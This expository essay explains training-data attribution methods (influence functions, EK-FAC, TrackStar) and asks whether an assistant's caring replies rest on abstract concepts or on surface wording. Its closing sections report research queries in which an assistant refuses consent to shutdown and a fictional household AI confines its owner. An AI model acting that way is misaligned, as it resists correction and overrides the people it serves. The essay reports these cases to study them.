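# What training-data attribution shows about whether an AI assistant's caring answers rest on abstract concepts or on surface matching

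## Recall, surface matching and abstract concepts as explanations of a caring answer

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a behavior of the model, such as a particular answer. Researchers use them because different processes can produce the same answer, and the documents that contributed most may help to tell those processes apart. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied one such method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the documents that most influence a large model's answer tend to share a theme with it, while those that most influence a small model's answer tend to share only words. This finding bears on whether an AI assistant's answer that sounds caring depends on anything more general than familiar wording.

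In an invented exchange, a user writes that her father died on Sunday and that she has not told anyone at work. The assistant answers: "I'm so sorry for your loss. You don't have to go through this alone. If it would help, I can draft a short message to your manager, or you can just tell me about him." A system could produce this decent reply in several ways, and the text does not show which one it used.

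### How training makes the reply likely

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for any reply of ordinary length, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. If the reply above were 60 tokens long and each token had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about one in a billion billion and a natural log-probability of about −42. Adding 1 to the log-probability makes the reply about 2.7 times as likely.

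Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the next token in a very large body of text. Nobody grades the text for kindness at this stage, but the task may still teach the model something about feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so some representation of a writer's or character's emotional state should help with prediction.

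Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to change how it behaves. Preference training is fine-tuning that uses human or AI judgments of which answers are better, and developers rely on it to turn a text predictor into a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, says it rewards its models for appropriate answers in sensitive conversations, and that it determines what is appropriate using both human feedback and data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character.

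An assistant's comforting words may be due partly to a novel in the pretraining data and partly to a rater who preferred the warmer of two drafts. Grosse and colleagues searched only pretraining documents. They describe their results as evidence about how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, which leaves open why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### What each explanation predicts about the documents

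Recall is the simplest explanation. The training data surely contain condolence letters, forum replies and helpline scripts, and the model may be reproducing one of them or stitching several together. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on reducing such copying, describes memorization as the storage and reproduction of exact or near-identical training sequences, and cites earlier findings that it is stronger in factual tasks than in reasoning tasks. If recall explains the reply, a search should turn up passages that contain most of it nearly word for word, and a handful of them should account for much of its log-probability. (A passage with thousands of copies in the data would complicate this, since its influence would spread thinly over the copies.)

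Some copying certainly happens. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 ordinary writing prompts to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched for the output in ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, about 7 to 15 percent of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear verbatim online. The median for human writers on comparable tasks was zero. Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of the generated texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. These were 2024 models, and the overlap was several times higher in explanatory writing than in stories.

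Such a count would be hard to interpret for a condolence. Aerni and colleagues note that a 50-character string can be a memorized rarity or just a common idiom, and condolences are mostly idiom. "You don't have to go through this alone." is 40 characters long, too short to be counted. With "I'm so sorry for your loss." in front of it, the text is 68 characters long and would be counted if any web page in the collection contained the two sentences together. Neither outcome would be good evidence that the model had stored a letter, since people at funerals say these things too.

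Surface matching could produce a caring reply without a stored letter. The model may have learned that text containing "my father died" tends to continue with "sorry", "loss" and "alone", and that polite messages often offer something with "if it would help". It could assemble an entirely new reply from such regularities, none of which has much to do with what a bereavement is. Sofroniew and colleagues mention "shallow pattern-matching" as one possible source of the concern that assistants express when users share troubling news. If the reply came from surface matching, a search of the training data should return documents that contain the same phrases, whatever the documents are about. Grosse and colleagues found a clear example when they traced a small model's answer to an arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips. Their search returned a legal text about the clips that secure an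 elevator car.

The remaining possibility is that the model uses an abstract concept of care. By this is meant an internal representation that becomes active when someone is in need, however the text describes the need, and that makes a whole range of attentive continuations more likely. Any text in which one person looks after another could have helped to form such a representation, so the influential documents should include some with little or no wording in common with the reply. (Having the concept is a separate matter from holding care as a value. A con artist has the concept.)

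Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the 2023 work, describes the test in similar terms. If models answered by splicing training sequences together, the influential sequences should include "expressions of near-identical thoughts"; sequences related at a more abstract, thematic level would be a sign of "higher-level concepts or representations". The elevator clips fit neither description, because a legal text about elevators does not express a similar thought to an arithmetic problem or share a theme with it. Surface matching is therefore a separate explanation from recall, although both depend on wording.

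Finding surface matches is only weak evidence against the concept explanation. Every model has to learn the string "you don't have to go through this alone" from somewhere, so documents that contain it should have some influence even on a model with a rich concept of care. The evidence would be much stronger if surface matches were all that turned up. A single reply can also have a mixed origin. The opening sentence of the assistant's answer is a formula that anyone might recite, but the offer to write to the manager responds to the detail that she has told nobody at work, and stock phrases about grief would not easily produce that offer.

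### Surface matches and abstract matches

The query is the prompt and answer whose origins researchers are trying to find. A surface match is an influential document that shares words or phrases with the answer but not its meaning. An abstract match is an influential document that shares the answer's theme, reasoning or attitude but little of its wording. A document that resembles the answer but did not make it more likely is neither kind of match.

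Each definition combines two quantities, the amount of shared wording and the amount of shared meaning, and both come in degrees. Consider what a document could have in common with the reply to the bereaved user:

- The same phrase. Any text with "you don't have to go through this alone" in it qualifies.
- The same topic. A guide to probate is about dead parents, and perhaps about employers, but contains no comfort.
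- The same reasoning. A neighbor sees that a man with a broken leg cannot clear the snow from his drive, and clears it. The path from trouble to practical need to offer is the same, on another topic.
- The same attitude. A mother's letter to a frightened son can be tender in the same way without mentioning death or offering to do anything.
- The same theme in another language, with practically no tokens in common.

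These steps are only roughly ordered. It is unclear whether shared attitude is more abstract than shared reasoning, and documents at the second step will usually overlap in wording as well, because writing about the same topic requires some of the same words. Documents that overlap heavily in both wording and meaning are the hardest to classify because neither definition covers them. They probably make up most of what people have written about comforting the bereaved.

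One remedy is to change the wording and measure the influence again. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the same research, Grosse (2023) describes doing this with a made-up fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a document that stated the fact hardly changed its influence, as long as the information stayed in the same order. Deleting the name reduced its influence to almost nothing. So for that document, the relation mattered more than the exact wording. Researchers could test a condolence the same way, using a paraphrase that drops every stock phrase but keeps the comfort.

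How researchers search the training data can also bias the result. Grosse's group first tried narrowing the data to documents that shared many tokens with the query, which greatly reduced the computation. In the talk he calls this unworkable because it missed documents related to the query at a more abstract level. Such a filter would find texts containing the phrase "sorry for your loss" but miss those that comfort someone in other words.

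Both definitions miss another kind of resemblance, resemblance in form. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected 303 replies by three language models to support-seeking posts on Reddit and had people mark each stretch of text as one of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating or advising. Most replies followed the same order, sometimes after a word of sympathy. They alternated paraphrase and validation, then gave advice and information, with more reassurance in between. The full template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the replies, depending on the model, against 40 percent of replies by people with a psychology background. On a fresh set of posts, it fitted 60 to 83 percent of replies from newer versions of the models and only 6 percent of top-rated Reddit comments. The drop from 40 to 6 percent suggests that the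 human figure depends heavily on who writes the replies, but the template fitted most of the models' replies in both samples.

A search for the documents behind such a reply might return letters with the same sequence of moves but no phrase or attitude in common with it. A complaints department, for example, can say it is sorry to hear about the delivery, call the frustration understandable and explain how to get a refund. Such letters would be very weak evidence of a concept of care, though a hasty reader would count them as abstract matches. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that raters judged the models' replies more empathic than the human ones. If the people who supply judgments for preference training have similar tastes, that stage may have rewarded the form itself.

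### Five candidate documents

The five documents in the table below are invented to help readers judge the definitions. Each is assumed to have a high attribution score for the reply to the bereaved user.

| Candidate document | Wording in common | Meaning in common | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tax firm's advertisement: "Facing an audit? You don't have to go through this alone." | One whole sentence | Almost none | Surface match |
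| A crisis-line manual with sample sentences for volunteers | Several sentences | Topic, reasoning, attitude | Unclear |
| A scene in a novel: a nurse wets a dying man's lips and moves a chair so that his daughter can sit close | A few words | Attitude | Abstract match, with a doubt |
| A Korean advice column that answers a reader whose mother has died | Practically none | Topic, reasoning, attitude | Abstract match |
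| An essay on what friends owe to the grieving | Topic words | Theme, some of the reasoning | Abstract match by the definition, but an odd one |

The advertisement is easy to classify only because the firm sells tax advice. If an undertaker had placed it, the topic would match too, and people could disagree about whether a sales pitch to the bereaved expresses a comforting attitude or only uses comforting words.

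The crisis-line manual is the hardest document to classify, and also the one we would most expect to find. It may have raised the probability of the reply through a sample sentence that the model repeats, through the order of steps it recommends, or through its explanation of why a volunteer should not rush to fix things. A single influence score for the whole document can't distinguish these possibilities, but scores for its parts might. Grosse and colleagues can divide a document's influence among its tokens, which sometimes shows that a single phrase accounts for most of it. If most of the manual's influence comes from the sample sentences, it is a surface match, whereas if most comes from the explanation about not rushing, an abstract match is the better description.

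The nurse scene and the reply may have tenderness in common, but the scene also contains a father, a daughter and a death, and a model could connect it to the query through those words alone. A scene in which a nurse settles a child with a broken arm would be a better test, because it is still tender but doesn't contain those words.

The Korean column is the clearest case of the five, since shared English phrases cannot explain its influence. Grosse and colleagues used translation for much the same purpose but in the other direction, translating queries into Korean and Turkish and measuring the influence of English documents on them. The column does not show which abstract similarity accounts for its influence. It has the same topic, attitude and format (a troubled message followed by a kind answer) as the assistant's exchange with the user, and any one of those might be enough.

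The essay meets the definition of an abstract match even if it isn't caring. Its author may argue coolly that friends owe the bereaved their company and should keep their advice to themselves. A model could use that argument to work out what a good reply contains, so the influence would be abstract, but the concept behind it would be something like obligation. An essay on why all consolation is useless would share the theme too. Whoever classifies the match has to record what the document and the reply agree on, because they can express opposite attitudes to the same subject.

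### Why the answer matters

People often report a loss without using any of the words for it. A user might write that she has two tickets for Saturday but only needs one now because her dad won't be coming after all, and ask how to return the other. If the assistant offers comfort only when it sees words like "died" or "loss", it will just give her the refund policy. An assistant with a concept of care that doesn't depend on those words could at least ask what happened.

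In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models of that time, including GPT-4o, on harder cases, such as a user who has lost a job and then asks about tall bridges. The models struggled with crises worded this indirectly. We would expect such failures if the models relied on surface matching, but they don't prove that the models did. A model might represent the danger and still answer the literal question because its training rewarded answering questions.

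Some evidence from a later model supports abstract concepts instead. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions that correspond to emotion concepts, just before the assistant began its reply. They used twelve prompts that each suggested an emotion without naming it, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning and who did not know what to do with the dog's things. All twelve activated the direction for "loving". In another experiment, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain. The activations changed with the dose, which is hard to attribute to the surrounding words. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) replies that part of their evidence is mixed, since these representations alter the output without the reorganization of attention, decision speed and motivation that defines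 emotion in biological systems. This is an objection to calling the representations emotions, and it has little bearing on the evidence that they depend on more than wording. None of these findings identify the training documents from which the representations came.

The question matters to developers because they cannot train an assistant on every situation it will meet. Anthropic gives this as a reason for explaining its principles to its models, which need to apply broad principles, rather than follow specific rules mechanically, to use good judgment in new situations. *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out the intended character of Anthropic's models, gives an example similar to the case of the bereaved user. Suppose that training teaches a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. Anthropic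 worries that the model would learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. The model would then be applying an abstract lesson to new situations, but a bad one. Anyone who finds that the influential documents share a theme with a caring answer therefore still has to identify the theme.

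## How an influence score is computed and what it estimates

The most direct way to learn whether a document contributed to an answer would be to retrain the model without it and see how the answer's probability changes. This is unaffordable for a large language model, because a single pretraining run costs millions of dollars and each document would need its own run. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of retraining through a calculation on the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much one observation can shift an estimate, and machine-learning researchers applied them to neural networks in 2017.

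### From a document's weight to the answer's probability

A language model's loss on a document is the document's negative log-probability, so a low loss means good predictions. L(z, θ) denotes the loss on document z when the parameters are θ. The classical derivation assumes that training on N documents produces the parameters θ₀ with the lowest possible average loss.

Now give one document, z, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift, and where they end up depends on ε:

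θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N has the effect of adding a copy of z to the training data, and −1/N removes one. Finding θ(ε) exactly would mean retraining after all. For a small ε, though, it is enough to know in which direction the best parameters start to move and how fast. At the best parameters the total loss has no slope in any direction, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

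where J is the average loss and ∇, the gradient, is the list of slopes with one entry per parameter. The equation holds for every ε, which means that its left side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction of parameter space. An extra copy of z pushes the parameters toward values that predict z better. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks that push in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move in those directions would worsen the predictions for other documents.

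The last step is the chain rule. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. Its change is its slope times the shift in the parameters, and for one added copy (ε = 1/N) this gives the influence score:

score(z) = −(1/N) ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

- N is the number of training documents, and θ₀ stands for the trained parameters.
- ∇f(θ₀) is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the direction in which a small change of parameters helps the answer most. The raised T means that its entries multiply the matching entries of what follows and the products add up (a dot product).
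- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix.
- ∇L(z, θ₀) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Since the loss is a log-probability with the sign reversed, the minus signs cancel, and the score is a dot product of two log-probability gradients with the inverse curvature in between.

The formula is a linear extrapolation, so it gives effects of equal size and opposite sign for adding and removing a document. Any other smooth function of the parameters can replace f, which is how later studies compute scores for a trait.

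A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the extra copy would make the answer about 10 percent more likely. For the invented 60-token condolence, that would raise the log-probability from −42 to −41.9. Scores for long and short answers are hard to compare because a document can affect more tokens in a longer answer.

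### An example with two directions

Suppose a model's parameters can move in only two directions, "wording" and "theme". The query is the reply to the bereaved user, and its log-probability gradient is (3, 2), so a shift in either direction makes the reply more likely, and a shift in wording does so somewhat faster. The gradient is (3, 0) for the tax firm's advertisement, which contains "You don't have to go through this alone", and (0, 2) for the scene with the nurse. This example uses invented numbers and omits the factor 1/N, which is the same for both documents.

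Without the curvature term, the advertisement scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9 and the nurse scene scores 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The advertisement ranks as the most influential document even though it shares only a sentence with the reply, so the model seems to rely on surface matching.

Now suppose the curvature is 9 along wording and 1 along theme. This would happen if predictions throughout the training data depended on the wording direction, so that moving the parameters along it raised the training loss a lot. An extra copy of the advertisement then shifts the parameters by only 3/9 along wording, where the query's slope is 3, so the advertisement scores 1. The nurse scene shifts them by 2/1 along theme, where the query's slope is 2, so it scores 4. The nurse scene now ranks above the advertisement, and the same model appears to rely on themes.

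Researchers never know the curvature exactly, and an error in it can change whether they report that an answer rests on abstract concepts or on surface matching. In the example, the ranking flips when the wording curvature passes 2.25, so someone who estimated it at 2 instead of 9 would still put the advertisement first. The correction doesn't inherently favor themes. If the curvature were 1 for wording and 9 for theme, the advertisement would win by 9 to 0.44. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on choosing data for steering a model's activations, describes the correction as favoring concept-specific influence over directions that broadly perturb the model. Researchers would have to test whether those broad directions in a real model have more to do with wording or with theme.

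### Why the classical formula fails and what replaces it

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Neural networks violate both assumptions behind θ₀. There is usually no unique best setting, because a network with more parameters than it needs can reach the same loss in many ways. Its parameters can then change in some directions without changing the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from the minimum, some curvatures can be negative. If the theme curvature in the example were −1, the nurse scene would score −4, as if training on it made a model less likely to comfort anyone.

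Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified what the usual repairs to the formula actually compute. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the parameters θ₀ that training happened to end with, whether or not they are optimal, and describes how they respond to a modified objective:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ D(zᵢ; θ, θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

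D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on a training document have moved from those of the finished model. For a language model, minimizing D is equivalent to training it on the finished model's own predictions instead of the tokens that came next. The middle term rewards the model for predicting document z. The last term penalizes distance from the finished model's parameters. Researchers choose the strength of this penalty, λ, which is called the damping. When ε is zero, both penalties vanish at the finished model, so it is already the best solution, even if its training was stopped early.

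The same derivation as before then gives

score(z) = −(1/N) ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the curvature obtained by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and I is the identity matrix. G has no negative curvatures, so adding λ to each makes them all positive and the inverse always exists. *Steering by Influence* points out that this makes the damped formula the exact influence for the PBRF, whereas it would only approximate the classical quantity.

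The formula is a first-order estimate, so it can estimate the PBRF poorly for larger changes, but it does well for removing single examples. Bae and colleagues trained five image networks on handwritten digits, removed individual training examples, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under the PBRF. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99, although the same estimates agreed poorly with actual retraining.

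A high score for the nurse scene means that training the finished model a little more on that scene, while holding its other predictions and its parameters nearly in place, would make the condolence more likely. This local adjustment doesn't show whether a model that had never read the scene would comfort the user less. A low score is also poor evidence that a document never mattered. The document could have been important early in training, when a concept of care was forming, and have a low score now because the finished model has nothing left to learn from it. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganizations of a model's representations for a similar reason, and they did not test how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that interest them.

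Damping can also change the ranking. The table applies different treatments of curvature to the two-direction example.

| Treatment of curvature | Advertisement | Nurse scene | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same in both directions | 9 | 4 | Advertisement |
| 9 for wording, 1 for theme | 1 | 4 | Nurse scene |
| 9 and 1, with damping of 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.67 | Nurse scene |
| 9 and 1, with damping of 10 | 0.47 | 0.36 | Advertisement |

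Heavy damping makes the calculation treat the directions more alike, so the ranking moves back toward the one computed without curvature. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. In the example this would be 0.5, which is too little to return the advertisement to first place.

### What each method assumes about curvature

A curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has more than 10²¹ entries. No computer could store a matrix that large, let alone invert it, so every practical method has to simplify it.

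The gradient dot product is the simplest method. It leaves out curvature, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions and that no two directions interact. This calculation ranked the advertisement first in the two-direction example.

LiSSA, an older and much slower method, makes no such assumption. It starts from a gradient and repeatedly corrects it, using curvature estimates from small batches of data, until the result approaches the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results can take thousands of steps, and the procedure has to start over for every query.

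EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, fits a simplified curvature matrix once per model and reuses it for all queries. They restricted it to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, and treated the rest of the network as fixed. They also ignored interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature matrix. Even these matrices are too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its matrix would have 16 trillion entries.

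An approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the size further. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the activations entering the layer and the gradient signal coming back from its output. K-FAC treats them as statistically independent, so the layer's matrix factors into a small matrix for the activations and another for the signals. Together these have 17 million entries in the example, and inverting them takes little compute. The factors determine a set of directions and a curvature along each. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions but recomputes the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the gradients in that direction.

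This correction could matter especially for distinguishing themes from wording. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If the tokens' contributions are independent, the measured curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but if they all point the same way, it grows with the square of that number. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions for grammatical roles may be close to independent across tokens, while directions for global topics would be correlated over long stretches. A method that assumed independence everywhere would underestimate the curvature of topic directions, by a factor of up to 512 for the 512-token sequences they used. This would inflate the scores of documents on the same topic as the query and make the model look more abstract than it is. EK-FAC avoids the worst of this error because it measures curvature with gradients summed over the whole sequence,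 but it can still miss correlations that don't line up with the directions it uses.

Ignoring interactions between layers makes it possible to split a document's score into one part for each layer. The score also splits by token, because the gradient is a sum over tokens. The token scores are only a rough guide to which passage mattered, because each one depends on the text before and after the token, and the highlighted token is the one before the token the model was learning to predict. For example, in "President George Washington", the influence from learning to predict "George" appears on "President".

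*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which makes different simplifications. It first rescales each entry of a gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software has already recorded. This is equivalent to giving every parameter its own curvature and ignoring interactions between parameters. TrackStar then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection and applies a second correction, using a curvature matrix for the compressed space. Finally, it scales the results to the same length so that a document can't rank high merely because its gradient is large. The scores are cosines between −1 and 1, so they rank documents but, unlike EK-FAC scores, don't translate into a change in probability.

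Scaling to the same length was the most useful of these steps. In one test, Chang and colleagues searched about 20 million Wikipedia sentences for those behind an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of particular facts. They measured the share of facts for which the top ten results included at least one supporting sentence. The share was 11 percent with the plain dot product and 36 percent with scaling to unit length. Adding either form of curvature correction brought it to around 40 percent. This tests whether the method finds sentences that state a fact, which is not quite the same as finding the influential ones. But the researchers also trained the finished model for one step on each of the top sentences. The gain in the fact's probability nearly doubled with unit length, from 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points, and rose further with curvature correction.

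TrackStar's full version combines an estimate of the curvature of the training loss with a second matrix, computed from the queries, which plays down whatever the queries have in common. The second matrix was added because the test prompts shared templates, such as "is located in the following country:", and the top documents tended to imitate the template instead of bearing on the fact. With it, the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten rose to 50 percent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to play down is "somewhat subjective". That choice is easy for facts but would be harder for caring answers. If researchers built the second matrix from a hundred condolences, the queries would share a comforting attitude, and TrackStar would play down the documents that could reveal a concept of care.

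### The 2023 validation

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, the local target that the damped formula is meant to estimate. They began with small networks, where they could compute the PBRF accurately, on five standard datasets, two for predicting numerical quantities and three for classifying images. For each of ten randomly chosen test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 training examples with EK-FAC, LiSSA and the gradient dot product, and correlated each method's estimates with the PBRF. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on every dataset, in a small fraction of the time, and both did better than the dot product.

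The results were similar for five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters. For a model of this size, the researchers could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimization steps on the modified objective. Nobody ran the check on the 52-billion-parameter model. To save memory on that model, the researchers also split each of the two small matrices in a layer into blocks. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, it slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC. Comparing the documents that influence small and large models therefore depends partly on the assumption that EK-FAC works about equally well at both sizes.

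EK-FAC and the dot product also gave visibly different results when the researchers used each to rank 100,000 training sequences for the 810-million-parameter model. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index," EK-FAC's top result was an article on Social Security that mentions how the index measures inflation, while the dot product's was a glossary for used-car buyers. Among the top 50 results, 36 of EK-FAC's contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the dot product's. For a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, the dot product returned instructions for a craft project, while EK-FAC returned a talk about Spartan warriors that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the assistant's answer.

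The curvature correction replaced a surface match with an abstract match in the invented example, but here it replaced documents of no visible relevance with surface matches. It seems to have removed noise and revealed a small model that relied on wording. This is somewhat reassuring, because a method that pushed themes to the top regardless of the model would not have produced this result. But it also means that a list of unrelated documents may reflect a poor curvature estimate more than the model itself.

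### Searching the training data

EK-FAC lets researchers multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature with little compute, but they still need a gradient for every document they want to score. Calculating these gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat the calculation for each query.

The word-overlap filter that Grosse and colleagues tried first was a version of TF-IDF, a standard search technique that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so sharing "condolences" counts for more than sharing "the". They kept the 10,000 best-matching sequences for each query and computed influence scores only for those. Such a filter can make any model look as if it relied on surface matches, because it drops documents like the nurse scene before they are scored. It also makes comparisons between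 queries unreliable, because a difference in their influential documents may come from the model or just from the words that the filter matched.

Their alternative was to share the work between queries. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one computation can serve many queries, provided that all the query gradients are in memory. Only a handful would fit at full size, since each is about as large as the model. The researchers compressed each layer's part of a query gradient into a low-rank approximation, which stores a large matrix as a few pairs of vectors. With 32 pairs, the scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries could fit in memory. The program could then go through the training data once, compute each document's gradient, compare it with all the query gradients and discard it.

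Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus. To decide how much to scan, they fitted a curve to the highest scores in a smaller scan and estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would need to search to find ten that scored as high as the filter's top ten. For most queries, they estimated about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or roughly 5 billion tokens, for their main experiments.

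TrackStar can search the full training set because its compressed gradients are small enough to store. Chang and colleagues stored one for each of the 365 million passages in their model's training data, which took 87 terabytes, and could then compare any query with all of them. But the compression loses detail. For their largest model, results were still improving as they kept more numbers per gradient, and they stopped at 65,536 because of memory limits. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such compression would work well, because the curvature correction makes most directions about equally important, so few can safely be dropped.

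A partial scan probably has its own bias toward documents that match in theme. If a single letter in the corpus contained most of the condolence word for word, a random sample would probably miss it, whereas any large sample would include thousands of scenes in which one person looks after another. The letter would then be missing from the list of top documents, even if it had the highest score in the corpus. Partial scans are therefore weak evidence against recall of a rare document. This matters less when comparing small and large models, because the letter would be missing from both lists.

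## What a 2023 study found behind assistants' answers

In a study published in August 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained research models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. None of these models underlies the commercial Claude assistants. The queries included simple facts, famous quotations, arithmetic, code, translation and conversations in which an assistant talks about itself and its goals. Nobody in these conversations needs comforting, so the study doesn't directly test caring answers. The closest cases are those in which the assistant refuses to be switched off or to trade safety for usefulness.

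The answers came from an early Anthropic assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four that the researchers analyzed. They treated its answers as fixed text and asked which pretraining documents would make each of the four models more likely to produce them. Anthropic calls this a top-down approach because it starts from the observable behavior of large models rather than from individual units and small circuits.

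The approach has a drawback for comparing models of different sizes. The smallest model might never have written such answers itself, and the gradient of a log-probability depends most on the tokens a model predicts badly. A weak model's top documents may therefore reflect the words it predicted worst, whether or not it had some grasp of the theme.

### An assistant that declines to be switched off

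In the "shutdown" query, a person says that an experiment is over and asks whether the assistant consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue "as long as possible".

For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 documents shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. Most of the influence came from the shared words. One document was a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution. Another, on Israeli coalition politics, argued that a government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". The same phrase also appeared in an attack on how colleges teach investing and in some advice about jobs and automation. A page of spam comments about CBD oil contained "as long as" and "I understand".

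The 52-billion-parameter model's top document was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave a ship's computer, Hal, behind. One man keeps his hand near the cutoff switch and starts to believe that Hal is lonely. In the second document, a man close to dying of thirst in the desert watches a snake and struggles to stay alive. A separate search of documents that shared words with the query ranked a different text first. In that text, the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue their way through a bad day. Grosse and colleagues see the same theme in all three texts, a desire to keep living or operating when an end may be near.

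The story of the man in the desert is the strongest evidence of the three because it has no AI, experiment or request for consent in it. The Hal scene is more ambiguous, since Hal says "I enjoy working with human beings" and the assistant says "I enjoy living and learning". A model could have connected them through this shared phrasing, the topic of computers and switches, or the wish to continue.

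The other eight documents in the top ten vary widely. In one, an alien interrogator weighs whether to let humanity survive. In another, a household AI locks its owner in for his own good. Others include a script for a chatbot that denies having any fear, a comment thread addressed to a visiting network of machines, and a legal argument that the state can't take anyone's bone marrow without consent. These five all share a theme with the query, but nearly every one shares a different theme. A story about a car dealer's unpaid truck and a conversation among geometric shapes have no obvious connection to the query.

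The large model's list also includes surface matches. The remaining document, a political commentary on terrorism, quotes a phrase about "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, and the assistant says its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment. The alien story contains "continue existing", the phrase that dominated the small model's results. So the difference between the two models is large, but one of degree.

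Grosse and colleagues left documents out of the published lists as spurious if almost all of their influence came from a couple of tokens. To identify these documents, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, about 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They excluded documents with a ratio above two thirds. These documents often looked irrelevant to the query, but the researchers could not tell whether they reflected errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the influence was real, the filter removed the most extreme surface matches and made every model look somewhat more abstract than it is. This would affect the comparison between model sizes less, because the small model's list consists of surface matches even after filtering.

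### A refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness

The answer to the "trade" query comes closest to expressing a value. A user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the helpfulness module has offered the other a deal in which the assistant gives one very helpful but slightly harmful answer now, in return for a harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that "encourages a race to the bottom" and recommends explicit constraints on harm.

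The small model's match, which scored 0.681, was an online comment about parody and misinformation. Its only connection to the query is the phrase "a race to the bottom". The large model's top match, which scored 0.126, was an article on designing agents that explore safely, in which a cleaning robot damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain. Adding a score to the log-probability multiplies the probability by *e* raised to that score. One more copy of the comment would therefore nearly double the probability of the refusal in the small model (a factor of about 1.98), while one more copy of the article would make the refusal about 13 percent more likely in the large one.

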